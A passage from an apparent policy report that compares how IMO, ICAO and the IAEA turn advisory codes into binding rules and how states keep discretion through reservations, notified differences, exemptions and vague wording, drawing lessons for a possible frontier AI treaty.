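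The choice between express and tacit acceptance could come up again with the new text. BIMCO wants any revised version to use tacit acceptance and is reassured that the committee did not vote on the question in 2025, because a decision never taken "does not set a precedent".

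## Advisory codes that later become binding

Many of the technical rules that governments update through tacit acceptance began outside any treaty. IMO often issues a detailed code as advice first, and governments decide years later whether to make it compulsory. If they do, they usually add a treaty clause that obliges parties to follow the code, rather than copying the code into the treaty. This is called incorporation by reference.

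### How one clause makes a code binding

SOLAS has a chapter on dangerous goods, but most of the detail is in the International Maritime Dangerous Goods (IMDG) Code, which covers how to pack, label and stow thousands of substances and which ones to keep apart. On 24 May 2002 the Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in one resolution. A companion text, IMO's *Resolution MSC.123(75)* (2002), rewrote part of the SOLAS chapter to refer to the code. The chapter defines the code as the 2002 text and any later amendments made through the convention's own amendment procedure.

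The SOLAS convention defines the International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code as the text adopted in 2002 plus any later amendments made under the convention's own amendment procedure, which lets governments object. If the definition covered only the 2002 text, governments would have to amend SOLAS as well as the code whenever they listed a new chemical. If it covered later amendments without requiring that procedure, the International Maritime Organization's Maritime Safety Committee could change the parties' legal duties by revising the code, and no government could object. An AI treaty could refer to a code of test methods in the same way.

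The 2002 resolution also contains a looser link to guidelines. Ships secure some cargoes according to a manual, which must meet a standard "at least equivalent to relevant guidelines" from IMO. The guidelines remain advisory, but a ship whose manual falls below their standard breaches the treaty. Ignoring guidance that SOLAS only refers to in a footnote is not a breach.

Governments argue over such wording. In May 2026 South Korea and SIGTTO, an association of gas tanker and terminal operators, proposed that flag states take IMO guidelines into account when approving gas carriers that run on certain new fuels. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026) records one view that careless drafting could indirectly make advisory guidelines compulsory. Another view was that the effect of guidelines alone would "depend entirely on the rigour" of each administration,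 so IMO should write them in detail and later consider moving the key provisions into binding instruments.

Drafters also mark legal status sentence by sentence. West P&I's *SOLAS* (2010), a notice from a mutual insurer of ships, explains that IMO's code for solid bulk cargoes uses "shall" for compulsory provisions, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. This lets one document contain both a binding rule and advice on how to meet it. But the word "shall" has no legal force by itself. IMO brought the code into use two years before the SOLAS treaty made it compulsory, and until then even the "shall" provisions were voluntary.

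### Dangerous goods

IMO's Assembly first adopted the IMDG Code as advice in 1965, and SOLAS made it binding on 1 January 2004. IMO's *Adoption of the International Maritime Dangerous Goods (IMDG) Code* (2002) justifies the change by the need for "a mandatory application of the agreed international standards". Efthimios Mitropoulos, then head of IMO, said the aim was uniform regulation worldwide, as MarineLink reported when the change took effect. A container packed in one country passes through ports in several others, so a state that departs from the common rules affects everyone who handles the container.

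The legal step took 19 months from adoption. IMO spent part of that time running courses on the code and invited participants from around 100 countries, according to MarineLink. Almost all of the delay came earlier, in the 36 years before governments decided to make the code binding.

IMO's *The International Maritime Dangerous Goods (IMDG) Code* lists the parts of the code that are still advisory, including most of the security provisions, several paragraphs on training, the chapter on incidents and fires, and the columns of the main list that give emergency schedules and describe each substance's properties. Some of these passages only explain the binding rules. The training and security passages largely concern staff ashore, and governments may have left them as advice because a treaty about ships reaches those staff less easily.

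Experts revise the code every two years. Some changes come from governments, and others follow the UN Recommendations on the Transport of Dangerous Goods, an advisory text that sets basic requirements for every mode of transport. The code has kept changing since it became binding, with amendments taking effect on 1 January in 2006, 2008, 2010, 2014 and 2016, according to a UK government treaty paper (2025). Updates can also start as advice. IMO invited governments to apply one recent set voluntarily from 1 January 2023, a year before it became compulsory, which gave shippers time to change their packaging and labels.

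### Radioactive material

One organization can also make another's advice binding. The IAEA first published its Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material in 1961. Despite the title, they bind only the agency's own operations and those it assists. They require stronger packages for more dangerous contents. Packages for highly radioactive material, for example, must withstand a nine-metre drop onto an unyielding surface and 30 minutes in a fire at 800°C.

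The UN Recommendations, the IMDG Code and ICAO's Technical Instructions for the Safe Transport of Dangerous Goods by Air all adopt the IAEA's regulations on transporting radioactive material. SOLAS makes the IMDG Code compulsory at sea, and Annex 18 to the Chicago Convention requires states to secure compliance with the Technical Instructions. A package that crosses one border by plane and the next by ship therefore has to pass essentially the same tests, although no government ever ratified the IAEA's regulations as a treaty.

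The IAEA's experts write the rules, and governments consent to them through procedures that IMO and ICAO already had. That consent may be weak because, although a state can object when the rules reach IMO, several expert bodies have agreed on the text by then, and an objection would leave the state's shippers with different rules at sea and in the air.

### Bulk cargoes and polar waters

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) first issued its code of safe practice for solid bulk cargoes, such as ore, in 1965. Compliance was voluntary unless a flag state wrote the code into its own law, so two ships could load the same cargo under different rules. In December 2008 IMO adopted a replacement, the International Maritime Solid Bulk Cargoes (IMSBC) Code. According to West P&I, ships could use it voluntarily from 1 January 2009 and had to comply from 1 January 2011, whatever their size or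 age.

This binding code has a procedure for cases its drafters did not foresee. If a shipper offers an unlisted cargo, the authority at the loading port assesses it. If the cargo may be hazardous, the authorities of the loading port, the unloading port and the flag state agree on conditions for carrying it. The loading port's authority must then apply to IMO within a year to have the cargo added to the code. Authorities may also grant exemptions for up to five years if the alternative measures are at least as safe.

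Ships in polar waters face ice, extreme cold and distance from rescue, hazards that rules written for the open ocean do not fully cover. IMO issued advisory guidelines for ships in Arctic ice in 2002 and extended them to the Antarctic in 2009. As traffic grew, governments wanted binding rules, and the Polar Code took effect through SOLAS and MARPOL on 1 January 2017. Its two parts, on safety and pollution, each have a binding section followed by an advisory one, so readers can tell a provision's status from its place in the document without checking for "shall" or "should".

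### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) wrote its existing rules on the assumption that ships have crews on board. Its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers ships on which software or people ashore do some of the crew's work. Before the code, autonomous ships had only IMO's *Interim Guidelines for MASS Trials*, which were advisory. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in May 2026 after nearly a decade of discussions, legal work and trials at sea, according to IMO (2026).

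The code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tons or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), and the IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ships as far as practicable. The shipping news site gCaptain reports that the IMO has put off the question of passenger ships. The code applies function by function, so it covers a fully crewed ship if software handles collision avoidance.

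Almost every provision of the code uses "should", but drafters wrote it so that IMO could later make it compulsory, and much of it reads like law. For example, a ship should carry a safety certificate from its flag state or an authorized body. Each remote operations centre, an office ashore from which people control ships, should have a certificate for every ship it operates.

Approval has five steps: preliminary design, approval of that design, testing and simulation, final approval, and operation. The applicant starts with a "concept of operations", which describes the ship, the tasks software will perform and the people who will supervise it. A risk assessment follows. During testing, the flag state may issue a provisional certificate that lets the ship start operating in a specified area for a specified period. Later changes can reopen the assessment. For instance, if staff ashore are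 approved to control one ship, the flag state may need to reassess before they take on a second.

Each ship should also have an operational envelope, the set of conditions, such as area, traffic and weather, in which it can operate safely. A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a fallback state that its designers have planned and tested. For example, a ship that loses communications after a security incident should stay in a fallback state until it has a secure link again. If the fallback fails, contingency plans apply.

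A human master is responsible for the ship at all times. The master may work ashore if nobody is on board but should be on the ship if anyone is. Several masters may take turns on one voyage, with only one in charge at any moment.

The third part of the code, on specific functions, is goal-based, meaning that it describes the result a ship has to achieve and leaves the method open. Each chapter starts with a goal, such as safe navigation. Functional requirements say what the ship must be able to do to meet it, and most come with expected performances that the flag state can use to judge a design. For example, one requirement is that people can override the navigation system. The matching expected performance is a control that is simple to operate, independent of the system it overrides and able to take effect immediately.

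A shipbuilder can meet this requirement with technology invented after the committee voted. But the code gives no number of seconds for "immediately" and no test for "simple". Its only sentence on software bias is that designers should prevent it. The overall benchmark, the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, is also a matter of judgement, so two flag states could follow the code in good faith and approve quite different ships.

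IMO left some questions open because it lacked experience, including whether the international standards for seafarers' training and watchkeeping should apply to people who control ships from shore. The code lets each flag state decide whether to treat a remote operations centre as an extension of the ship's bridge. One delegation had argued that nobody yet knew enough about how these centres work to settle the question. IMO plans to add guidance on training first and binding standards later.

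The lawyer Friedman (2026), working from a late draft, argues in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that the code contradicts itself, because it defines autonomous functions as running without human intervention and then requires human oversight. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the adopted text calls a system autonomous if it determines its actions without intervention "under specified conditions", and a person can stand by in case those conditions cease to hold.

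Friedman also points out that the code deals mainly with risks to the ship's own systems, and much less with the harm those systems could do to others. A ship that interferes with a coastal state's communications, or unintentionally collects information near its coast, might lose its right of innocent passage, which allows foreign ships to cross territorial waters. The voluntary code leaves that dispute to the coastal state, which can refuse to accept the ship. A binding code would have to specify whether other states must accept its certificates.

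### The experience-building phase

IMO has planned an experience-building phase between the voluntary code and a binding one. During it, governments and companies will report how the voluntary code works in practice. The committee agreed to the phase in May 2026, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how to run it. Japan had proposed a standard feedback form. One Sea, an association of companies that develop autonomous ships, wanted strict deadlines. Other delegations warned against a heavy reporting burden and pointed out that many developing countries lack the staff to oversee such ships.

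The committee's next session should settle the framework, a reporting template and the specifications for a shared data store. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026, so as of early December the phase was named and scheduled but had no agreed method.

According to the road map that IMO attached to its report, work on the binding text will begin in 2028, drawing on the data and on reviews by IMO's specialist bodies. The committee would adopt the binding code and a new SOLAS chapter incorporating it by 1 July 2030. Both would enter into force on 1 January 2032. Before then, the committee will assess whether the code is mature enough and may change that date.

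IMO has already postponed its codes for autonomous ships once. In 2022 it planned to adopt the voluntary code in the second half of 2024 and bring the binding one into force on 1 January 2028, according to *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code*, by the shipping lawyers Cain and Orford (2022). In 2023 the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members survey ships on behalf of flag states, reported that adoption was still due in late 2024 for the voluntary code and in early 2026 for the binding one. In December 2024 the IMO committee delayed the voluntary code by about a year and a half, to 2026, and the binding one by four years, to 2032 (IACS, 2026). In May 2026 several delegations called the current timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036.

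### Learning first or staying voluntary

The case for starting with a voluntary code is that nobody yet knows enough to write good binding rules. Georgios Kasimatis argues in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* that autonomous ships will take many forms and that safety rules need to mature through practice. He writes for DNV, a classification society that sells assessments of such ships, so he has a commercial interest in a flexible system. His argument is still a good one, because a binding code written in 2026 would have rested on a few trials, and IMO might have put early mistakes into law.

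Autonomous ships must still comply with SOLAS while the new code is voluntary, so the regulatory gap is smaller than the word "voluntary" suggests. If a ship meets a SOLAS requirement by following the code instead, its flag state should record the exemption or equivalent arrangement on the ship's SOLAS certificates.

The advisory phase may not produce the evidence IMO needs. Japan's current trials involve four ships and two remote operations centres. Suppose that one conventional cargo ship in a thousand sinks each year. Fifty equally safe autonomous ships would lose one ship every 20 years on average, so a few years without a sinking would be very weak evidence that they are as safe as conventional ships. Reports of near misses, software faults and fallbacks would be more useful, but governments can choose whether to send them. The careful administrations are probably the most likely to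 report, so IMO may learn least about the flag states where a vague code would cause the most trouble.

Earlier codes took far longer to become binding than IMO plans for this one.

| Code | First advisory text | Binding from | Years as advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goods | 1965 | January 2004 | 38 |
| Solid bulk cargoes | 1965 | January 2011 | 45 |
| Polar waters | 2002 | January 2017 | 14 |
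| Autonomous ships | 2026 | January 2032 (planned) | 5½ (planned) |

The table understates the risk because it includes only codes that became binding or have a date for becoming so. IMO's 1981 code for nuclear merchant ships, for instance, is still advisory. But the code for autonomous ships has a timetable and a planned SOLAS chapter, whereas the dangerous goods and bulk cargo codes had no deadline when IMO first issued them. Shipowners may also press for binding rules, since an autonomous ship is of little use in international trade if foreign ports can turn it away.

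Governments can also learn after rules become binding. South Korea proposed modelling the new phase on the one for IMO's convention on ballast water, which ships carry for stability and which can spread invasive species. That convention was already binding when its experience-building phase began in 2017, so governments collected data on rules that ships had to follow. Learning was slow there too. More systematic sampling and stricter checks on treatment systems apply only from 1 May 2029, according to the Greek business site newmoney's *Ο Διεθνής Ναυτιλιακός Οργανισμός (ΙΜΟ) βάζει στο τραπέζι νέο πλαίσιο*. The bulk cargo code suggests another route, which is to include a procedure for unforeseen cases in binding rules.

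IMO might have been able to adopt a short set of binding rules for autonomous ships in 2026. Few delegations seem likely to have opposed duties to have a human master, keep records and report serious incidents, and the software tests could have remained advisory. IMO chose to keep the whole code voluntary, and under the road map none of it becomes binding by default if governments fail to agree by 2030. One view in the May 2026 debate was that the quality of the rules should take precedence over that date. That is reasonable, but it also gives governments that prefer a voluntary code a respectable reason to ask for more time.

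## How much discretion states keep

Governments that accept a binding rule still keep some freedom over how, and sometimes whether, they apply it. In shipping and aviation this freedom takes five main forms, all lawful.

### Five lawful ways to depart from a rule

A reservation is a statement a state makes when signing or joining a treaty to exclude a provision or change its effect on that state. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows reservations unless the treaty rules them out or they are incompatible with its object and purpose. The Council of Europe's AI convention allows only one reservation, which is for federal states. When another party accepts a reservation that excludes a duty, that party no longer owes the duty to the reserving state either.

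A difference is a notice to ICAO that a state's own rules or practices depart from an international aviation standard. States can make reservations only when joining a treaty, but they can notify a difference at any time, even from a standard that ICAO adopted decades after they joined.

National authorities can grant exemptions or accept equivalents for particular ships, aircraft or companies. An exemption releases one of them from a rule that everyone else must still follow, while an equivalent is a different way of reaching the same level of safety.

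The fifth form of discretion comes from how a treaty's rules are worded. Many SOLAS rules require something to be done "to the satisfaction of the Administration", meaning the government of the flag state. Such a rule sets no fixed level of safety, so the government decides what is enough.

| Form | What changes | Who decides | How other states find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation | A state's duty under a treaty provision | The state, on joining | The treaty's custodian circulates it |
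| Notified difference | A state's duty under an aviation standard | The state, at any time | ICAO and the state publish it |
| Exemption | The duty of one ship, aircraft or company | The national authority | A certificate on board a ship; IMO circulates some cases |
| Equivalent arrangement | The means of meeting the rule | The national authority | At sea, through a report to IMO |
| "To the satisfaction of the Administration" | Nothing formally | The national authority | Usually they do not |

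A state fails to comply with a rule that binds it if it departs from the rule without using one of these routes, or uses one without meeting its conditions. Liberia would plainly fail to comply if it let a ship sail with a lifeboat winch that no surveyor had tested. If it approved an unusual winch after trials showed that it worked at least as well as the standard one, it would instead be accepting an equivalent.

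### Articles 37 and 38 of the Chicago Convention

Article 37 requires states to seek the highest practicable uniformity, but only in matters where uniformity would help air navigation, and "practicable" leaves room for argument about cost and capacity.

Article 38 deals with states that depart from a standard. ICAO's *Amendment to the Note on the Notification of Differences* (2016) lists three situations in which a state must notify ICAO immediately: it does not comply with a standard in all respects, it does not bring its regulations into full accord with one, or it adopts regulations that differ from one in any respect. When a standard is amended, a state that does not change its own rules has 60 days from the amendment's adoption to notify the Council or explain what it plans to do.

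A state must notify ICAO when its rule differs from a standard, even if the rule is stricter. ICAO's *Note on the Notification of Differences* sorts differences into three categories. Category A covers national rules that demand more than the standard, Category B covers rules that reach the same objective by other means, and Category C covers rules that protect less and cases where a state has no rule. If the standard were 40 hours of training for a pilot's licence, a country that required 50 would file under A and one that required 30 under C. Stricter rules matter because a state may apply them to foreign aircraft that meet only the international standard. Stating the same requirement in other words is not a difference, and ICAO complains that some states have reported too many of these changes in wording.

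Notifying a difference does not count as voting against a standard. ICAO's *State letter EC 6/3-20/71* (2020), which sent governments an amendment on facilitation (border formalities and travel documents), enclosed one form for disapproving the amendment and another for notifying compliance or differences. A majority of states can stop an amendment by disapproving it, but it still takes effect however many states file differences.

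Recommended Practices have a lesser status than Standards. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices*, which the Council presented to member states in July 2013, defines a Standard as a specification whose uniform application is "necessary" for safety or regularity and to which states "will conform". Uniform application of a Recommended Practice is only "desirable", and states "will endeavour to conform" to it. Article 38 does not require states to notify differences from Recommended Practices, though ICAO urges them to.

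ICAO also issues Procedures for Air Navigation Services, detailed instructions on matters such as how controllers and pilots phrase clearances. Article 38 does not require states to notify differences from these either. But according to ICAO, Annex 15 to the convention requires every state to publish its significant differences from standards, practices and procedures in its Aeronautical Information Publication, the official manual for pilots and airlines that fly there. A pilot can therefore look up how a state's procedures differ from ICAO's, if the state has kept its manual up to date.

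### Whether Standards bind

Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the Standards are legally binding. Those who say they are not start with Article 38, which lets a state depart from a Standard, without anyone else's agreement, if it finds compliance "impracticable" or "deems it necessary" to have a different rule. They doubt that a rule is binding if each state can exempt itself by giving notice. The convention also says that the Council designates the Standards as annexes "for convenience", which suggests that governments did not mean them to have the same force as the treaty.

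On the other side, the duty to notify makes little sense unless a Standard applies to states that have not notified. Under ICAO's definition, states "will conform" to a Standard and must notify "in the event of impossibility of compliance". The treaty's test is only whether compliance is impracticable, and the treaty prevails where the two conflict. Standards also have legal consequences, since they set the minimum for mutual recognition of airworthiness certificates. An aircraft that failed a standard when it was certified must carry a list of its shortcomings and needs permission from each country it enters.

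According to the European Commission's *Report on the application of Council Decision (EU) 2023/746* (2025), EU members must agree a common position before the ICAO Council votes on Standards, because EU law requires one for decisions with legal effects. This is only modest evidence that Standards bind under international law, since a text can have effects inside EU law without being binding outside it.

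Over the high seas, states have almost no discretion. Article 12 of the Chicago Convention makes the rules established under the convention the rules in force there, and a state cannot opt its aircraft out of them.

Elsewhere, a state that has notified a difference is not breaking the Standard on either view. The views diverge when a state departs from a Standard without giving notice. That state has broken Article 38 on both views, but if Standards bind, it has also broken the Standard. The better reading is that a Standard binds by default and a state can opt out by giving notice, though the arrangement then depends on states actually doing so.

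### How many states give notice

ICAO's *Manual on Notification and Publication of Differences* (2019) reports that more than 70 per cent of states had no effective system for identifying where their national rules differed from international standards and notifying ICAO. The figure comes from the audits behind a study that the Council presented in 2013.

ICAO's *Report on USOAP CMA Results* (2016) gave an even worse figure for 2013 to 2015. The share then fell, according to ICAO's reports for 2016 to 2018 (*USOAP Report 2016 2018*), 2019 to 2021 (*USOAP CMA Report*) and 2022 to 2024 (*Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*).

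| Period | States without an effective notification system | States that had trouble publishing significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Audits before the 2013 study | more than 70% | not given |
| 2013–2015 | more than 75% | more than 80% |
| 2016–2018 | more than 50% | more than 80% |
| 2019–2021 | more than 45% | more than 80% |
| 2022–2024 | less than 40% | 80% |

The improvement is probably real, but the table may overstate it. Between full audits, ICAO often checks only the questions that a state failed last time, which can turn a failure into a pass but cannot reveal that a system has deteriorated. The figures in the right-hand column have barely changed in a decade, and they matter more to a foreign pilot, who reads the national manual and has little reason to look at ICAO's files.

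The figures also measure whether a state has a working procedure rather than whether it has reported every difference. A state with a good procedure can still overlook a Standard, and a state without one can have an energetic official who files everything.

ICAO has an electronic system in which states record, for each Standard, whether they comply or how they differ. ICAO reports that 43 per cent of states used it during 2022 to 2024. Response rates for single amendments can be just as low. When ICAO changed its security standards in 2018 and asked governments to report compliance or differences, 80 states replied, out of 192 members at the end of that year. The others may have complied, or they may not have checked.

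The 2013 paper attributed the gaps mainly to weak procedures and shortages of staff and training. Annexes changed often, and some of their language was ambiguous, especially in translation. Performance-based standards, which resemble the goal-based rules for autonomous ships, made it even harder to judge whether a national rule complied. ICAO was also slow to publish the differences that states reported. In some cases it took an average of 22 months after an amendment became applicable, which discouraged states from reporting promptly.

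Rich administrations also miss deadlines. In 2024 the EU's aviation safety agency was late with its own rules, so EU law was not ready for changes to the annexes on charts and aeronautical information. EU members had to notify temporary differences, which the European Commission reports they did three weeks after the changes applied. *Member States share EFOD experience to strengthen implementation* (2025), from the intergovernmental European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), describes a workshop where officials from 15 European countries discussed the practical difficulties of electronic filing.

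Airservices Australia's *Differences from ICAO Standards, Recommended Practices and Procedures* explains that Australia publishes its differences online, except those on security. A public list of gaps in a country's airport security would help attackers. Any regime that covers security as well as safety has this problem, and rules on protecting AI model weights would too.

National authorities can also exempt individual airlines or airports from their own rules, and other states are less likely to notice these exemptions. ICAO found that more than half of states had no legal basis for exemptions in their main aviation law between 2013 and 2015. Between 2022 and 2024, 35 per cent still had trouble granting them properly, often because they had no criteria or did not review the risks, and some did not document any departures from the rules.

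### Exemptions and equivalents at sea

SOLAS has no counterpart to Article 38. A party can object to a new amendment, but it cannot later notify IMO that it has decided to follow a different lifeboat rule. Instead, the convention gives flag states defined powers over individual ships.

A flag state may exempt a ship from any of the regulations if the ship does not normally sail abroad but has to make a single international voyage in exceptional circumstances. The ship must still meet safety requirements that the flag state considers adequate for the voyage. The flag state may also exempt a ship with novel features from the rules on construction, fire protection, life-saving equipment or radio if applying them would seriously impede research into those features. For this second exemption, the ship's safety must also be acceptable to the governments of the countries it will visit, and the flag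 state must send its reasons to IMO, which circulates them. In both cases the ship carries an exemption certificate that port inspectors can read.

A flag state may accept an equivalent to what SOLAS requires if it satisfies itself, by trial or otherwise, that the substitute is at least as effective. It reports the details and any trial results to IMO. The cruise ship *Oasis of the Seas*, which entered service under the Bahamas flag in 2009, has lifeboats that hold 370 people each, although IMO's code limits a lifeboat to 150. The larger boats reduced the number of launches needed for a ship that carries several thousand passengers. Without a procedure for equivalents, the owner would have needed an amendment to the code or a smaller ship.

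The discretion that vague wording gives states has fewer safeguards. Neither a certificate nor a report to IMO shows what a particular government accepted as satisfactory. IMO has acknowledged the problem, and in 1998 it issued a circular of interpretations whose title refers to "vague expressions" in the SOLAS chapter on fire safety.

### Private surveyors

Private organizations hold much of this discretion. Classification societies write technical rules for building ships and check that ships meet them. They grew out of insurers' need to know which ships were sound. Most large registers use them as the "recognized organizations" that survey ships under SOLAS. Members of IACS, their main international association, class more than 90 per cent of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage.

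Delegation can make rules more uniform. A handful of classification societies survey ships for dozens of flags, and IACS publishes common interpretations of unclear IMO rules, which its members apply unless the flag state tells them otherwise. A Liberian and a Maltese ship surveyed by the same society may therefore face more similar requirements than two ships surveyed by different governments.

Delegating ship surveys to classification societies is difficult because the shipowner pays the society and can move to another one. Under SOLAS, the flag state therefore remains responsible and must "fully guarantee" that the survey is complete and efficient, whoever carries it out. A compulsory IMO code has set standards for recognized organizations since 2015. But a flag state that delegated surveys because it had no surveyors is poorly placed to check the work.

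Courts have disagreed about the responsibility of classification societies. After the tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in 1999, France's highest court upheld the conviction of RINA, the Italian society that had classed the ship. After the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, American courts rejected Spain's claim against the American Bureau of Shipping. The first case was criminal and the second civil, and the courts applied different national laws, so owners and coastal states cannot rely on a single international rule.

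### A nuclear-powered merchant ship

Leaving aside icebreakers, only four nuclear-powered merchant ships have been built, one each by the United States, West Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union. The rules for them combine most of the devices described so far.

Suppose the owner of the bulk carrier orders a new ship with a reactor and registers it in Liberia. Chapter VIII of SOLAS, which binds Liberia, contains no design standard for reactors. The reactor installation must satisfy the flag state and receive its approval, and the flag state must make sure that there are no "unreasonable" radiation or other hazards to the crew, the public, waterways, food or water. Surveys must take place at least once a year.

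The detailed standards are in the Code of Safety for Nuclear Merchant Ships, which IMO's Assembly adopted in 1981. The code is advisory, and Chapter VIII mentions it only in a footnote. Its drafters wrote it for conventional ships with pressurized light-water reactors, the type common in power stations, so much of it does not fit the reactors cooled by molten salt or lead that several developers now propose.

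The owner must then prepare a safety assessment of the power plant and the ship, which Liberia approves if satisfied. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, the three largest registers, have no nuclear power stations, so they would have to borrow the expertise to review such assessments, probably from a classification society and from the nuclear regulator of the country that built the reactor.

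Chapter VIII forbids governments to exempt a nuclear ship from any SOLAS regulation, but the same governments decide which hazards are unreasonable. A ban on exemptions achieves little if the drafting leaves them much wider discretion.

The countries the ship visits provide the stronger check. The Netherlands must receive the safety assessment far enough in advance to judge the ship for itself. Before the ship enters Rotterdam, Dutch officers may carry out a special control to verify its certificate and check for unreasonable hazards. The Netherlands may also refuse entry, since international law gives ships no general right to enter foreign ports. New Zealand has banned nuclear-powered ships from its internal waters by statute since 1987. In 1989, ports in the Soviet Far East turned away even a Soviet ship, the *Sevmorput*.

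Liberia's approval is therefore necessary but achieves little by itself. The owner would have to persuade every government on the route, or the governments would have to agree in advance whose assessment they will trust. In the 1960s, the United States negotiated separate agreements for visits by its own nuclear ship, the *Savannah*. That approach can work for a single demonstration ship but is impractical for a fleet.

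IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agreed in June 2025 to revise the 1981 code and gave the technical work to its sub-committee on ship design and construction, with a start planned for 2026. IMO has not yet adopted a new text, so the 1981 version remains the current advice. An updated code would help governments judge new reactors, but they could ignore it unless IMO made it compulsory, and ports could still refuse entry to the ships.

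### A price worth paying, or a loophole

The usual defence of discretion is that it keeps countries in the system. ICAO's members range from states with hundreds of airliners to states with almost none, and many could not have met every Standard on the day it took effect. If the only choices had been full compliance or leaving, some would have left, or the Standards would have been weak enough for every member to meet. Discretion also lets countries adopt stricter rules, under Category A.

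This defence is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows which states would have stayed out of a stricter convention. SOLAS is a partial counterexample, since most of the world's states joined it even though it doesn't let them opt out of any rule they choose at any time. But its parties may have needed an opt-out less because so many of its rules leave the judgement to them, and governments that give up one kind of discretion may ask for another.

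Critics call discretion a loophole, and the evidence best supports them where other states cannot see it being used. If Peru learns that another country trains its pilots for fewer hours than the Standard requires, it can ask questions or refuse to recognize their licences. It has nothing to respond to if the country never filed the difference, or if a foreign official approved a fire door too readily. Of the five devices, vague wording is the worst in this respect and the notified difference is the best, even though it allows a state to depart from almost any Standard.

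This is a reason for a frontier AI treaty to set a precise test for dangerous capabilities and let governments report how their rules differ from it, rather than impose a duty to test "adequately" that every government could say it had met. The aviation record also suggests that many governments would need staff and training before they could report these differences accurately.

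## Nuclear safety and nuclear safeguards

The IAEA makes binding agreements with governments to keep nuclear material out of weapons, and sends its own inspectors. But it publishes non-binding standards to prevent accidents at the same reactors, and governments review each other's safety reports.

| | Safety | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Main treaty duties | General duties and a regular national report | Declare all nuclear material and admit inspectors |
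| Detailed rules | Advisory standards | Part of each state's binding agreement |
| Who checks | Other governments | IAEA inspectors |
| Response to failure | Questions and criticism from other governments | A finding by the IAEA's Board, and possibly referral to the UN Security Council |

### The safety standards

The IAEA publishes its safety standards in three tiers. The Safety Fundamentals set out ten principles, including that the organization running a facility has the main responsibility for its safety. The Safety Requirements state what must be done to satisfy the principles, using "shall". For example, a reactor design must have several independent layers of protection, so that one failure does not release radioactive material. The Safety Guides recommend ways to meet the requirements, using "should".

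No tier of the IAEA's safety standards legally binds a state that runs its own nuclear programme, even where the text says "shall". The standards do bind the IAEA in its own operations and states in projects that the agency assists. A government that obtains a research reactor through the agency must apply them to that reactor. It does not have to apply them to a power station that it buys from a foreign manufacturer, unless its own law or the contract requires it.

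Many national regulators use the IAEA's safety standards when they write their own rules. The agency also sends teams of experts to examine a country's regulator or the operation of a plant, but these are advisory services for states that request them, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). The agency's regulations on transporting radioactive material became binding because IMO and ICAO adopted them, but no comparable treaty makes its reactor standards binding.

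### The 1986 conventions

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On 26 September that year, governments adopted two conventions at the IAEA.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to report an accident "forthwith" if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety. The state must tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected when and where the accident happened, and then supply data such as the size of the release and the weather. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but do not have to. The convention needed only three states to join before it took effect, which it did on 27 October 1986, a month after adoption.

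The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency lets a state ask for help. Other parties must decide promptly whether they can provide it and on what terms, but they have no duty to provide it.

Governments probably agreed to these treaties quickly because the treaties required little of them until an accident happened. The treaties did not require anyone to change a reactor.

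### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Governments adopted a treaty on preventing accidents, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, eight years later, in 1994. It entered into force on 24 October 1996 and covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must have a regulator with enough authority, money and staff, and must separate it from bodies that promote nuclear energy. Parties must also give priority to safety, assess plants throughout their lives and prepare for emergencies.

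The convention's preamble describes these duties as a commitment to fundamental principles "rather than of detailed safety standards". A state must make all reasonably practicable improvements to plants that already existed when it joined. If it cannot make a plant safe enough, it should plan to shut it down, but it may consider its energy needs and the economic effects in timing the shutdown.

The IAEA calls the Convention on Nuclear Safety an incentive convention because it relies on the parties' common interest in safety rather than on control or penalties. It works mainly through peer review. Every three years, each party reports on how it meets its duties, and the others question the report in writing and then at a meeting in Vienna. For the April 2026 meeting, reports were due in September 2025, written questions in December and answers in March. At the meeting, countries present their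 reports in groups and agree on a review of each one. The debates are confidential.

Hibbs (2015), in *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*, explains the theory behind peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. If many governments raise the same concern about a country, its regulator learns that something probably needs to change, and standards converge over time. But reviewers see mainly what the reporting government chose to write. In its 2010 report, Japan asserted that it "has ensured implementation" of the convention. In March 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Hibbs concludes in retrospect that Japan had fallen short of the convention, especially on the independence of its regulator and the siting of plants.

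### The Swiss amendment

Soon after the accident, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's standards and its expert reviews compulsory. According to Hibbs, China, India and the United States were among those that rejected this as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed a narrower amendment to Article 18 of the convention, which covers design and construction. The text, reproduced in the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015), would have required plants to be designed and built with the objectives of preventing accidents and, if one happened, avoiding releases that cause "long-term off-site contamination". These objectives would "also be applied to existing plants" to identify and make appropriate improvements.

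The clause on existing plants caused most of the disagreement. At the review meeting in spring 2014, the parties did not agree on the amendment, but two thirds of those voting decided to hold a diplomatic conference on it. A working group under Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and now head of the IAEA, met eight times to prepare. The convention allows a conference to adopt an amendment by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails, but the parties chose to proceed by consensus, so a single opponent could block the amendment.

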